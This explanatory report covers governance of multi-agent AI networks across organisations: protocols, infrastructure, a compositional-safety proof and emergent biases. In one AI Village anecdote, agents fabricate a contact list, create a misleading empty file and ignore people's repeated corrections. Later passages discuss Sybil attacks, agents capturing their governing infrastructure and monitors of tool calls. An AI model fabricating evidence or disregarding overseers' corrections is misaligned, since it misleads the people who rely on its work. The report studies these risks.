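# Governing networks of AI agents that act across organisations

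## AI agents, their tools and the boundaries between organisations

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly plans, acts through tools and observes the result to pursue a goal. Companies and private users have agents write code, answer customers, compare prices and make purchases. Much of this work involves another organisation, such as a shop, a bank or a supplier, which may run agents too. Agents with different owners then exchange requests and make commitments, and each may call on further agents and services. The resulting network can span many organisations, none of which designed it or can inspect all of it. Governing it raises questions that commerce between people settled long ago: whom an agent acts for, what it may agree to, who keeps the records, who can stop the activity and who is liable for a loss.

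### The agent loop and the tool call

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, for the Australian government. The report divides an agent into three parts. The language model plans. The harness, a program around the model, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model for the next round. The scaffold is further software that supplies particular tools, memory and services. Because the cycle of action and feedback repeats, an agent can change its approach when an action fails, which is not possible with a single prompt and reply.

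Agents take most actions through tool calls, which are requests to outside programs or services such as a database, a payment system or a booking site. The model writes out which tool to use and the details of the request, and the harness sends the request and returns the answer to the model as text. The harness can also hold a request until a person approves it, so an organisation can decide how much an agent may do alone.

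A pump manufacturer is running short of bearings. It gives its purchasing agent a spending limit and the goal of having 2,000 bearings at the factory by the end of the month. The agent plans and makes a tool call to the stock database, which returns a count of 300. It plans again and asks a supplier's sales agent for a price. The price is too high, so the purchasing agent proposes a larger order at a lower unit price, and the two agents agree. The purchasing agent then books space on a truck through a freight firm's agent and pays the supplier through a payment tool. The manufacturer is the purchasing agent's principal, the organisation on whose behalf it acts. The supplier and the freight firm, with their agents, are counterparties. The payment tool is neither a principal nor a counterparty, because it carries out requests and has no goal of its own.

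### What links one agent to another

Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when each can affect what another does or knows. In the bearings purchase, the agents most obviously affect one another through messages. A message may be free text or a form with fixed fields, and it may travel over a shared protocol such as MCP (for tools) or A2A (for other agents). Agents can also affect one another without exchanging messages.

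Agents can spread a mistake through a shared file. Reid and colleagues recount a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list. Agents that came across the file took its existence as proof that the list was real. The four spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. This is one anecdote from an experiment, but mistakes could spread between agents in the same way through a company's shared drive or order book.

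Markets link agents even more loosely. Large retailers already run systems that change prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices, so one seller's discount affects the prices other sellers' systems set. If a rival pump maker's agent is buying from the same small stock of bearings, each agent's orders push up the price the other pays, even if neither manufacturer knows that the other has an agent.

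### Three settings for governance

A contract can cover a link between two companies, but a link to an unknown agent on the open web may not be covered by any rules. Reid and colleagues therefore sort deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. In a singular setting, one organisation governs every agent. In a federated setting, several organisations share agreed rules. In an open setting, there is no common authority. The manufacturer could buy its bearings in any of these settings, but its powers would be very different in each.

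| Setting | What the manufacturer can see | What it can change | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Singular:** it owns the bearing plant and the trucks, and runs all the agents | Every agent's instructions, messages and logs | Any agent's goal, permissions or model, and the format of their messages | Any agent at any step; it can also return the work to an earlier saved state |
| **Federated:** three separate firms trade on a marketplace with agreed rules | Its own agent's records, the messages that reach it, and whatever the rules oblige others to disclose | Its own agent; the rules only through the other members or the marketplace operator | Its own agent; a completed deal only through a cancellation period or a dispute process |
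| **Open:** the agents meet on the public internet | Its own agent's records and whatever the stranger sends or publishes | Its own agent, including whom it may deal with | Its own agent, and any payment that has not yet left |

Even in the singular setting, owning every agent does not guarantee control. Agents can act faster than people can review their work, and when someone shuts down a supervising agent, the sub-agents it launched may keep running unless the command is passed down to them. But the remedies are all up to the manufacturer, even when it rents its language model from a vendor, because Reid and colleagues treat the two companies as jointly deploying one agent.

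They compare the federated setting to aviation. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, yet it is routine because the International Civil Aviation Organization sets a framework that covers both. Agents would need a similar agreement, plus shared technical systems for matters such as identity and message formats. The participants may write the rules together, or a mediating party such as a marketplace operator may set them.

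The manufacturer gives up the power to undo a deal by itself. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, realises during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit in its own access system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Within one company, a manager could cancel the order, but here another firm holds a commitment and may already be shipping goods. The buyer's practical recourse is therefore the marketplace's dispute process.

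In the open setting, the purchasing agent might find a cheap supplier through a web search. The manufacturer may then be unable to tell which company the sales agent represents, or whether it is dealing with an AI at all. Reid and colleagues advise it to assume that any such counterparty could be hostile. It can restrict its own agent, for example by letting it collect quotes but not accept them. Or it can leave the agent broad powers but have it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards, checking their compliance through shared services such as identity registries. Reid and colleagues call this voluntary arrangement polycentric governance and judge most of the infrastructure for it immature.

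Common rules are more developed for payment than for the other parts of a transaction. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the card issuer recognise when an agent, rather than the cardholder, has made a purchase. A single order can therefore pass through more than one setting. The manufacturer could negotiate with a stranger under no common rules and still pay through a system that has them.

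The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which commissioned the work, goes further in its own 2026 summary, also entitled *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. It claims that the available controls depend entirely on how much governance the interacting agents share, and not on the agents' architecture, task or scale. "Entirely" seems too strong, because the main protection that the full report offers a company acting alone in the open setting is to lock down its agent, which is a change to the agent's design. Shared governance determines who can act on the network as a whole, but an agent's design still limits how much damage its owner can suffer or cause.

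### Four practices under strain

Reid and colleagues pick out four practices that organisations already apply to single agents and that become harder across a network.

- **Attribution** means tracing an outcome to the agents and principals whose actions produced it, and if the bearings arrive late the evidence lies in the logs of three firms.
- **Authorisation** means ensuring that each agent acts within a mandate from its principal, including when one agent hands part of a task to another.
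- **Oversight** means keeping agents' activity visible to people who can interpret it and intervene, which grows harder as the number of agents and messages rises.
- **Evaluation** means establishing, before deployment and throughout use, that the agents and the system they form are fit for purpose, since agents that pass their own tests can still fail in combination.

### How far deployment has gone

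Every part of the bearings purchase has a counterpart in commercial use, but the full chain of agents was still a projection in August 2026. Software from the company Pactum negotiates with suppliers for Walmart within limits that Walmart sets, and humans negotiated for the suppliers when Reid and colleagues wrote. HappyRobot's agents negotiate rates with truck operators by phone and email for freight companies that include DHL and Ryder. These agents also dealt mostly with humans.

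Reid and colleagues found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare inside companies. Firms mostly ran either productivity agents for their own staff, whose output a person or a test could check, or narrow customer-facing agents with strict limits. Many had several agents but did not connect them across business functions. Coding was an exception, since coding agents launch worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Agents serving different employees could also come into contact through documents and calendars. The finding rests on consultations with selected firms, including online marketplaces, insurers and start-ups, and the acknowledgements name ten people. It is a fair indication of what informed practitioners saw in mid-2026, but it can't be used to estimate the percentage of firms whose agents coordinate.

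Consumers have adopted agents faster. Four weeks after that report appeared, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that browses the web, sends email and books travel (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). By 21 October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, according to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026). A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase exceeded $200. Spending ran so far above expectations that in the first week Meta had to work with Stripe, its payment processor, to raise the credit limits that restricted Muse's purchases.

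The number of accounts overstates regular use. Internal Meta data from some weeks after the launch, described by The Information in *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, showed that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. These figures and Zuckerberg's may come from different dates, so dividing one by the other would not give a reliable retention rate. They still indicate that Muse had millions of active users within weeks of its release.

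OpenAI's rival product, Dots, launched in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that the company opened it to the $20 tier and to users in Europe on 2 December, but she gives no number of users. Dots can send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. OpenAI has also switched them on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, according to its announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Employees of those organisations can therefore have a personal agent even if nobody there planned a multi-agent system.

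Most businesses have yet to decide how to handle AI agents acting for customers. An agent can fill a cart and pay, but the retailer decides whether to admit it, and PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describes retailers making different choices. The developers of the Personal Agent Protocol, a proposed standard for how agents and businesses interact, say access is now all or nothing, because either a company blocks the agent or the agent signs in as its user and can do anything the user can. Their proposal adds intermediate levels of access. A hotel, for example, could let any agent search for rooms, show reservations once the user has signed in, and accept a booking only with the user's approval.

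Meta is working on the protocol with partners that include Shopify and Walmart. Its finance chief, Susan Li, expects personal agents eventually to deal with businesses' own agents instead of clicking through websites. Meta has a financial interest in that forecast because it plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps to complete a sale. Li also said that adoption "will likely be uneven", because some businesses are wary of giving up their direct relationship with customers, as Osmonbekov notes.

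A business can be dealing with agents long before it adopts any such standard. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can force an agent to disclose that it is one, because it can use the page meant for human customers, and capable agents increasingly solve the puzzles that websites use to keep software out. A supplier that built and tested its sales agent for human buyers may already have purchasing agents among its customers. It would then be operating in a federated or open setting while its managers still believed they governed every agent involved.

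## How networks of agents become infrastructure

A purchasing agent that orders through a web page meant for people has to work out from the page what it can ask for. Agents can connect more directly to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and to other agents through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Both protocols are published rules for the form and order of messages, which let programs exchange requests even if their developers have never spoken.

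### One order, step by step

Suppose the pump manufacturer's purchasing agent needs to get a price for 2,000 bearings, and the supplier's sales agent accepts requests over A2A. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, the purchasing agent first fetches the sales agent's Agent Card, a file describing what the sales agent offers. The card is normally at a fixed path on the supplier's web domain, so the manufacturer can find it there if it already knows the domain. Otherwise, the manufacturer can get the card from a private registry, or an employee can enter it directly.

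The card names the company behind the agent, the protocol versions the agent supports and the ways a caller may log in. It also lists the agent's skills, with example requests and accepted formats. The supplier writes all of this, so a claim such as offering quotes on any bearing within the hour may not have been independently tested.

The purchasing agent then logs in, for instance with a key that the supplier issued earlier, and sends a message. The message can combine text, files and structured data such as the part number, quantity and delivery date. The sales agent may answer at once. If the quote will take longer, it opens a task with its own identifier and a status that the purchasing agent can check. If the sales agent needs a delivery address, the status changes to "input required" and the task pauses until the address arrives.

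To prepare the quote, the sales agent has to look up stock and prices inside the supplier's company, which it can do through MCP. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools in a standard format. The sales agent's software sends the stock server the name of a tool and a part number, and gets a count back. A second call fetches the price. If a discount needs a manager's confirmation, the pricing server returns a question instead of a price, and the software repeats the call with the answer attached. *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, by MCP's two lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), describes this procedure.

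The manufacturer sees none of these calls. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the caller receives its output but cannot see its reasoning, memory or tools. The quote comes back as a document or data file, and the task's status changes to "completed". That status records only that the supplier's software has finished, and the stock count behind the quote could still be wrong. A completed task accepts no further messages, so the purchasing agent has to open another task to haggle, which it can group with the first under a shared conversation identifier.

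### What the protocols fix and what they leave open

| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| **Connects** | An agent's software to tools and data | One agent to another |
| **Standardises** | How to list tools, call one, ask for missing input and authorise a caller | The Agent Card, messages, task statuses, login methods and delivery of results |
| **Leaves open** | How a server keeps track of a job that takes several calls | How to search for agents, and how the other agent does its work |
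| **Current version** | 2026-07-28, with the next due on 30 March 2027 | 1.0.1, with 1.1 at release-candidate stage in November 2026 |
| **Created by** | Anthropic, released November 2024 | Google, announced April 2025 |

Until July 2026, an agent's software and an MCP server kept a session open, and the server could record what had happened in it. MCP's designers deliberately removed these sessions, so each request is now handled separately. This makes it easier to spread heavy traffic over many machines but leaves a gap in MCP's support for longer jobs. If the supplier's order server has to keep track of a half-finished order, its developer must make it issue a reference number, and the sales agent's model must send that number back with the next call.

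Work on agent identity is also unfinished. An MCP request contains the name of the program that sent it, but the program supplies that name itself. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity among the priorities for coming releases. Neither protocol settles whether a quote binds the supplier or whether the purchasing agent had the authority to accept it, so two companies can follow both specifications exactly and still dispute what they agreed.

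Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) dates MCP's move to December 2025. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and on 17 August 2026 AAIF announced A2A's transfer in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The transfer changed less than Google's donation had, because A2A only moved from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio to its specialised body (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026).

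According to Techzine, the AAIF has a Governing Board for strategy, budget and membership policy and a separate Technical Committee. A smaller group, MCP's Core Maintainers, has more direct influence on what that protocol contains because its members review proposals and help decide which ones enter a release. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets a timetable of two releases a year. In the month before each release, only critical fixes can go in, and they need a vote of all the Core Maintainers.

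### Infrastructure outside the agent

MCP and A2A are early examples of agent infrastructure, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines as technical systems and shared protocols that are external to agents and designed to shape how agents interact with their surroundings and what effects they have. The definition excludes what an agent needs simply to run, such as memory or rented computing power.

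The usual way to make an agent safer is to train it further or rewrite its instructions. Chan and colleagues compare this to driver training. Traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras also make roads safer, and they work on drivers of every skill level, wherever they trained. Agent infrastructure would play the role of these road features. The manufacturer cannot retrain the supplier's sales agent, but it can insist on dealing with that agent through a system that records who is responsible for it.

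Chan and colleagues identify three functions of agent infrastructure. Attribution ties actions and other information to particular agents, their users or other parties. Interaction covers how agents deal with counterparties. Response means detecting and remedying harmful actions. They list nine components of this infrastructure and describe the list as incomplete.

| Function | Component | Use in the bearings purchase |
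|---|---|---|
| **Attribution** | Identity binding | Links the sales agent to the supplier as a legal entity |
| | Certification | Backs up, or withdraws, a claim about the sales agent, such as which tools it can use |
| | Agent IDs | Identify this running copy of the sales agent and point to its certificates |
| **Interaction** | Agent channels | Keep agents' traffic on the supplier's site apart from people's |
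| | Oversight layers | Let an employee step in before the purchasing agent pays |
| | Inter-agent communication | Carries the request and the quote |
| | Commitment devices | Enforce the agreed price and delivery date |
| **Response** | Incident reporting | Lets the manufacturer report an agent that sells stock the supplier does not have |
| | Rollbacks | Void or undo a mistaken order |

A2A fits the row on communication. Its Agent Card describes a service that the supplier offers at an address, so it differs from the agent ID that Chan and colleagues want for each instance. An instance is one running copy of an agent with its own user, history and tools. They want separate IDs because two copies of the same agent can behave differently and may deserve different treatment.

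Some of these components are useful to a company acting alone. The manufacturer can put an oversight layer around its purchasing agent whatever its suppliers do. But agent IDs and communication protocols work only if other organisations recognise them. Chan and colleagues suggest that organisations with few resources could start with the components that do not depend on wide adoption, though they take no firm position on priorities.

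Rules for agents are harder to enforce than traffic rules. A public authority owns most roads and can fine a driver who ignores a red light, but on the open internet nobody can oblige a stranger's agent to carry an ID. Chan and colleagues propose using access as an incentive instead. Web browsers warn people about sites that lack a secure connection, and a certification system could likewise warn agents against dealing with counterparties that lack certain safeguards. This would work only if enough companies heeded the warnings for uncertified agents to lose business.

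### When others come to depend on the network

Chan and colleagues write about systems that people design for a purpose, but a network of agents can also become infrastructure without a plan. Such emergent infrastructure is a network of agents, tools and conventions that others come to rely on, although nobody designed or governs the whole. For example, if most factories in a region bought their parts through agents, a fault that spread through the network could stop production, even though each firm had set out only to automate its own purchasing.

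Sociologists studied how technology becomes infrastructure long before language models existed. In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (1996), Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder examined a computer system for sharing data among biologists who worked on the same species of worm. The biologists liked the system, but many did not use it routinely, often because their laboratories lacked suitable computers or anyone who could set them up. Star and Ruhleder concluded that a technology is infrastructure only in relation to people who organise their work around it. For example, a city's water supply is infrastructure to a cook but not to a plumber whose job is to work on it. They also observed that infrastructure builds on the equipment and habits already in place, which they called the installed base, and that people tend to notice it when it breaks.

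Popularity is weak evidence that a network has become infrastructure, because the test is who would be stuck if the network failed. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software development kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Use is almost certainly growing fast, but automated systems can download the same package each time they set up a machine, and a developer who tries a tool once would not miss it if it vanished.

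The most detailed evidence comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Stein collected 19,388 public MCP servers, which together offered 177,436 tools, and matched 3,854 of the servers to download records. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million between January 2025 and February 2026. Servers mainly for software development and other IT work made up 90% of downloads, while those for business management, finance and customer service made up 5%. Programmers are therefore the group most likely to depend on MCP already. There is much weaker evidence that a purchasing department would depend on it, which fits the finding of Reid and colleagues that companies seldom connect agents across business functions.

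Stein could count only public servers, not the private ones that companies also build. The public data show agents gaining tools with more serious effects. Tools for changing something, such as editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months of the study. The number of public servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

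#### Shared registries

Agents and their developers need somewhere to find these tools. Stein took most of the servers from GitHub, a general site for sharing code, and 2,437 from Smithery, a registry for MCP. The official MCP registry was about a tenth of Smithery's size in February 2026. So no single MCP registry had become indispensable, but much of the network relied on older code-sharing and download services that weren't built for agents. These services are an example of what Star and Ruhleder call an installed base.

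A buyer that knows which company to ask can find its agent at the fixed path on the company's own domain, without a central registry. A manufacturer looking for new suppliers does need a directory, and whoever runs a popular one could decide which suppliers the manufacturer's agent considers. The Linux Foundation has taken on the Agent Name Service, which is meant to provide discovery and verifiable identity and could fill part of this role.

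#### Tools that agents help to write

Agents increasingly help to build the network as well as use it. Stein searched the public history of each server's code for traces of AI coding agents. Any one of four traces was enough: a change that credited an AI as co-author, a settings file for an AI coding tool, a contribution from a known bot account or a mention of such a tool by name. The share of new servers with a trace in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The summary on the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* page gives the January 2026 figure, 55%. Anthropic's Claude accounted for 69% of the servers with traces.

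Stein regards the count as an underestimate, because developers can use AI without leaving a label. It could also be an overestimate, because a settings file shows only that someone prepared a project for an AI tool, not that the tool wrote the server. Part of the rise may also come from coding agents that credit themselves automatically. Stein separates tools that people conceive and agents help to write from tools that agents might one day conceive and build alone. The 62% is not evidence of the second kind, because the traces don't show who had the idea. Even so, many companies' agents probably now run tools that other agents partly wrote, and a compromised tool could reach every agent that installs it.

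#### Conventions that outlast their reasons

MCP's sessions show how an early choice can persist. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that the original designers pictured one AI application talking to a server on the same computer, where a lasting connection made sense. Lasting connections worked badly for large distributed services, but developers had built on them, and they stayed in the specification for about 20 months. The maintainers now promise at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature, which protects companies that depend on it but also keeps known weaknesses in use for longer.

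A2A's move to version 1.0 was more abrupt. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* guide for developers, the new version changed how messages indicate their type, and even changed the label for a task in progress from "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING". Software written for the old format can't read the new one without changes. If a supplier never updates its sales agent, other companies may have to keep supporting the old version for years.

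Maintainers can revise these conventions, but agents also pick up habits that are in no specification and that nobody can end by giving twelve months' notice. One such habit is treating a file's existence as proof of what its name suggests, as the agents in the AI Village did with their imaginary contact list.

### Adoption, competition and lock-in

A common protocol becomes more valuable as more companies use it. If 100 manufacturers each want to deal with 100 suppliers, they may need 10,000 custom connections. With one protocol, every company builds a single interface, 200 in all. A new supplier that adopts the protocol can reach all 100 manufacturers at once, which it could not do with a technically better protocol that nobody uses. These network effects tend to favour whichever standard gets ahead first.

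MCP has such a lead for tools, but A2A's position is less certain. A2A Protocol's own announcement, *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), reports over 150 supporting organisations and live use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. However, support can mean little more than lending a logo, and Rijo reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use the protocol. The best measure of whether A2A has become infrastructure would be the number of tasks that pass between agents with different owners, which neither figure gives.

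Other protocols are also contenders. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists two alongside MCP and A2A: the Agent Communication Protocol, for messages in several media, and the Agent Network Protocol, for finding agents without a central directory. Meta and its partners are developing the Personal Agent Protocol, which covers how consumers' agents approach businesses. MCP could also compete with A2A, even though the two share a foundation. A2A's developers give the two protocols separate roles, but MCP's August 2026 roadmap made messaging between agents a priority.

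Some overlap is useful because it leaves companies an alternative if one protocol develops badly, but it also creates security risks. An agent that receives requests over A2A and passes them on over MCP has to reconcile two sets of assumptions about whom to trust, and *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* warns that attackers can exploit the gaps. In the bearings purchase, the sales agent might correctly establish that a request came from the manufacturer, then query the price database with the supplier's own broad permissions. The database could not detect that an outsider had prompted the query.

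Open protocols should make it easier to change vendors, because the manufacturer could replace its purchasing agent without its suppliers having to change anything. But it is harder to transfer what the old agent has learnt. On 7 December 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the software company Notion published a joint letter, *Interoperable Context* (2026), promising to support standards that let customers carry information from one agent to another. The promise covers documents, instructions and reusable skills, but the companies accept that conversation histories, memories and personalisation may stay private to an agent or its platform.

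That exception could matter more than the promise. A purchasing agent that has negotiated with the same suppliers for two years may have notes on which of them lower their prices and which deliver late. If these notes count as the platform's memory, a manufacturer that changes platforms loses them. The letter is a statement of intent with no deadline, from four companies with an interest in attracting each other's customers. Anthropic and Google did not sign it, although it cites MCP as one of the standards to build on.

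### Who controls the infrastructure

When Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation, it wrote that neutral governance there would keep the protocol independent of any vendor. A2A's developers now make the same argument for the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). The AAIF counted 305 member organisations in October, including a Canadian bank and the Gates Foundation (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), but membership does not equal influence over the text of a protocol. One of MCP's two creators is still a lead maintainer, and the code repository for Agent Skills, a format for reusable instructions that the AAIF also hosts, is still in Anthropic's account.

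Concentration is growing in another way. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* page lists MCP, A2A, Agent Skills and two gateways, along with other software for building agents. A gateway is a checkpoint between agents and the tools or models they use. Since July 2026, the headers of MCP requests sent over the web have had to include the name of the tool being called, so a gateway can allow or refuse a request without reading the rest of it. A company can run its own gateway as a convenient way to oversee its agents. If many companies rented gateways from a few providers, those providers could cut off a tool for all of them, deliberately or by mistake.

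Because A2A's licence is open, anyone unhappy with its direction may copy the protocol and change it. But a standard is more useful when more companies use it, which weakens the threat to leave. A supplier that made its own version would be free of the maintainers' decisions but would have nobody to trade with. A credible challenge would need several large companies to leave together, and those companies are the most likely to have a say already. Small firms have to rely on the maintainers' goodwill and on the notice periods.

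Agents could also capture the infrastructure meant to govern them, much as an industry gains control over its regulator in regulatory capture. Agents, or the companies behind them, could do this by flooding a shared system with false identities. Chan and colleagues discuss this as a Sybil attack, in which one person creates many fake identities to undermine a network such as an online vote. In incident reporting, a dishonest supplier could have hundreds of apparently unrelated agents complain about a rival. Identity binding would make this harder, but it would also give attackers a reason to target the identity infrastructure.

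Agents could also gain influence by writing the infrastructure's code. They already help to write tools. If they also write the registries, gateways and certification checks, an error or bias common to one model could appear in both the supervised agents and the software that supervises them. Stein's study has a milder form of this problem, because it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the tools and Claude was also the most common AI contributor to the servers. As a check, 14 specialists labelled 100 tools each, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool observed, reasoned or acted.

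None of this amounts to capture yet. People still vote on what goes into MCP, and an agent that helps write a server gains no power over the rules the server follows. The nearer problem may be that agents can no longer be tracked through the infrastructure. Stein's method works because developers publish their tools, and Stein expects it to stop being useful if agents start building whatever they need on the spot.

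## Why safe agents can form an unsafe network

Organisations can check their own agents before connecting them to others. The pump manufacturer tests its purchasing agent, the supplier tests its sales agent, and each goes live once it passes. The resulting network may still be unsafe, because a property that every agent has individually may not hold for the network as a whole.

Some properties of individual agents carry over to the network. If no agent can make a payment above $5,000, the network will contain no agent payment above $5,000. Properties that depend on totals or combinations may not carry over, since ten agents can each respect the $5,000 limit and still spend $50,000 from an account that holds $20,000. Reid and colleagues conclude that governance has to target the system of interacting agents, because its failures "do not decompose across individual agents". Checking the agents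 separately therefore cannot settle whether a network is safe, though this does not mean that networks of safe agents are usually unsafe.

### A proof with three capabilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a short formal proof. Its model consists of capabilities, such as searching for flights or querying a database, and rules by which some capabilities produce others. A rule can require several capabilities, and it fires only when all of them are present. The model can be drawn as a directed hypergraph, a diagram in which each capability is a node and each rule is an arrow that may start from several nodes at once.

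The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything that A can lead to. We compute it by starting with A, applying every rule whose preconditions are all present, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears. Capabilities are never used up, so the set can only grow, and the process ends because there are finitely many capabilities. If F is the set of forbidden capabilities, A is safe when cl(A) contains no member of F.

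Suppose a supplier's service agent can read customer records, and an agent run by the supplier's marketing agency can publish on the web. Disclosing the records is forbidden, and the only rule for combining capabilities is that "read" and "publish" together produce "disclose".

| Starting capabilities | Does the rule fire? | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {read} | No, "publish" is missing | {read} | Yes |
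| {publish} | No, "read" is missing | {publish} | Yes |
| {read, publish} | Yes | {read, publish, disclose} | No |

This one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that two safe sets always make a safe set when combined. In practice, the marketing agent might ask for a success story, receive a customer's order history from the service agent, and post it.

The failure depends on the rule having two preconditions. If every rule had only one, anything the two agents could reach together would trace back, rule by rule, to a single starting capability. The agent with that capability could reach the same result alone, so checking that agent would have revealed the problem.

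### How far the proof reaches

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Logicians knew in the 1970s that conjunctive rules behave this way, and security researchers have studied for decades how people combine permissions to gain access that nobody meant to give them. Spera's contribution is to apply the idea to AI agents.

Some of the paper's other theorems are wrong. One states that additional capabilities bring diminishing returns, but the three-capability example contradicts it: adding "publish" to an empty set gains one capability, while adding it to "read" gains two. Another places recognising a minimal unsafe set (one that becomes safe if any member is removed) in a class of problems with no known fast solution. But this takes only one closure calculation for the whole set and one more with each member left out in turn, and Spera shows that closures are quick to compute. The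 central proof doesn't rely on either theorem.

The model also covers what agents could do rather than what they will do. It assumes that agents pool their capabilities, which requires some link between them. It cannot represent an agent that declines to use a capability, so a service agent that never sends records to outsiders still counts as able to read them. A service agent that reliably kept the records inside the company would fix the failure here, so Spera's claim that no improvement to the components can fix it is too strong.

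Spera also measured how common joint preconditions are. Of 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public datasets, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several capabilities at once. These steps are mostly mundane; in Spera's example, booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check. The figure shows that the structure behind the proof is common, but it does not measure harms or near misses. An automated rule identified the joint preconditions, and in one of the datasets Spera checked it against human labels on only a tenth of the records. Replications on two further datasets were still pending when the paper appeared.

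A joint check is easy for an organisation that knows every agent's capabilities and all the rules. It pools the capabilities, computes one closure and looks for anything forbidden. Across organisations, nobody has a full list of capabilities. An A2A Agent Card shows the skills a company chooses to advertise, not the tools behind them. The marketing agency could also give its agent a new tool without telling the supplier. And before the disclosure happened, somebody would have to think of the rule that links reading and publishing.

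### Guarantees that survive combination

Engineers routinely build reliable systems from separately checked parts, so checks on parts can guarantee something about the whole. One approach is to give each part a contract, which *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes as an assumption about the part's surroundings paired with a guarantee that the part must meet if the assumption holds. For example, a refund agent's contract may include the assumption that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and the guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit.

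Contracts could prevent the disclosure of customer records. The service agent guarantees to mark every message that contains customer data as confidential. The marketing agent assumes that confidential material arrives marked, and guarantees never to publish marked material. The service agent's guarantee satisfies the marketing agent's assumption, so the pair cannot disclose the records, and each company can check its own agent. This is consistent with Spera's proof because the contracts govern how each agent treats the other, as well as requiring that neither can disclose records alone.

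The guarantee can fail if another agent joins. A translation agent between the two might drop the confidentiality mark, and the marketing agent would then publish the records without breaching its contract. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its own formal method. Reusing the proofs for individual modules saves work, but whether the modules are compatible still depends on the combination. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, found no general framework for building up guarantees in multi-agent systems of arbitrary shape. It lists contracts between agents as a research direction.

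Nobody can yet prove that a language model will always mark confidential data correctly. Contracts are more credible where ordinary software can check them. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* defines contracts over an agent's tool calls, which a monitor can follow during a run. A monitor can easily detect a refund above the limit, but it would have trouble detecting a customer's order history paraphrased in a marketing text.

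### Biases that emerge from interaction

Spera's proof is about what agents can do, but their preferences can also differ between individual and group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) found this using a naming game. In each round, two agents drawn at random from a population of 24 each picked a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents could see their last five interactions but were not told that they belonged to a population. Even so, populations of all four models tested settled on a single name, three of them within about 15 rounds per agent.

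The more important result for safety came from a version with only two names, Q and M. Agents with no memory showed no statistically significant preference in any of the four models, yet the populations favoured one of the names. Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened in Llama 3.1. Agents picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 first choices and 48.7% of the time in the second interaction, both consistent with no preference, but 56.3% of the time in the third. By then, agents had histories, and they responded differently to mirror-image ones. Agents that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q 45% of the time, while those that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time. This made M slightly more common and so more likely to succeed in the next round, and its advantage grew until everyone used it.

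Agents that stuck to a different name could also overturn an established one. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and which name was already in use.

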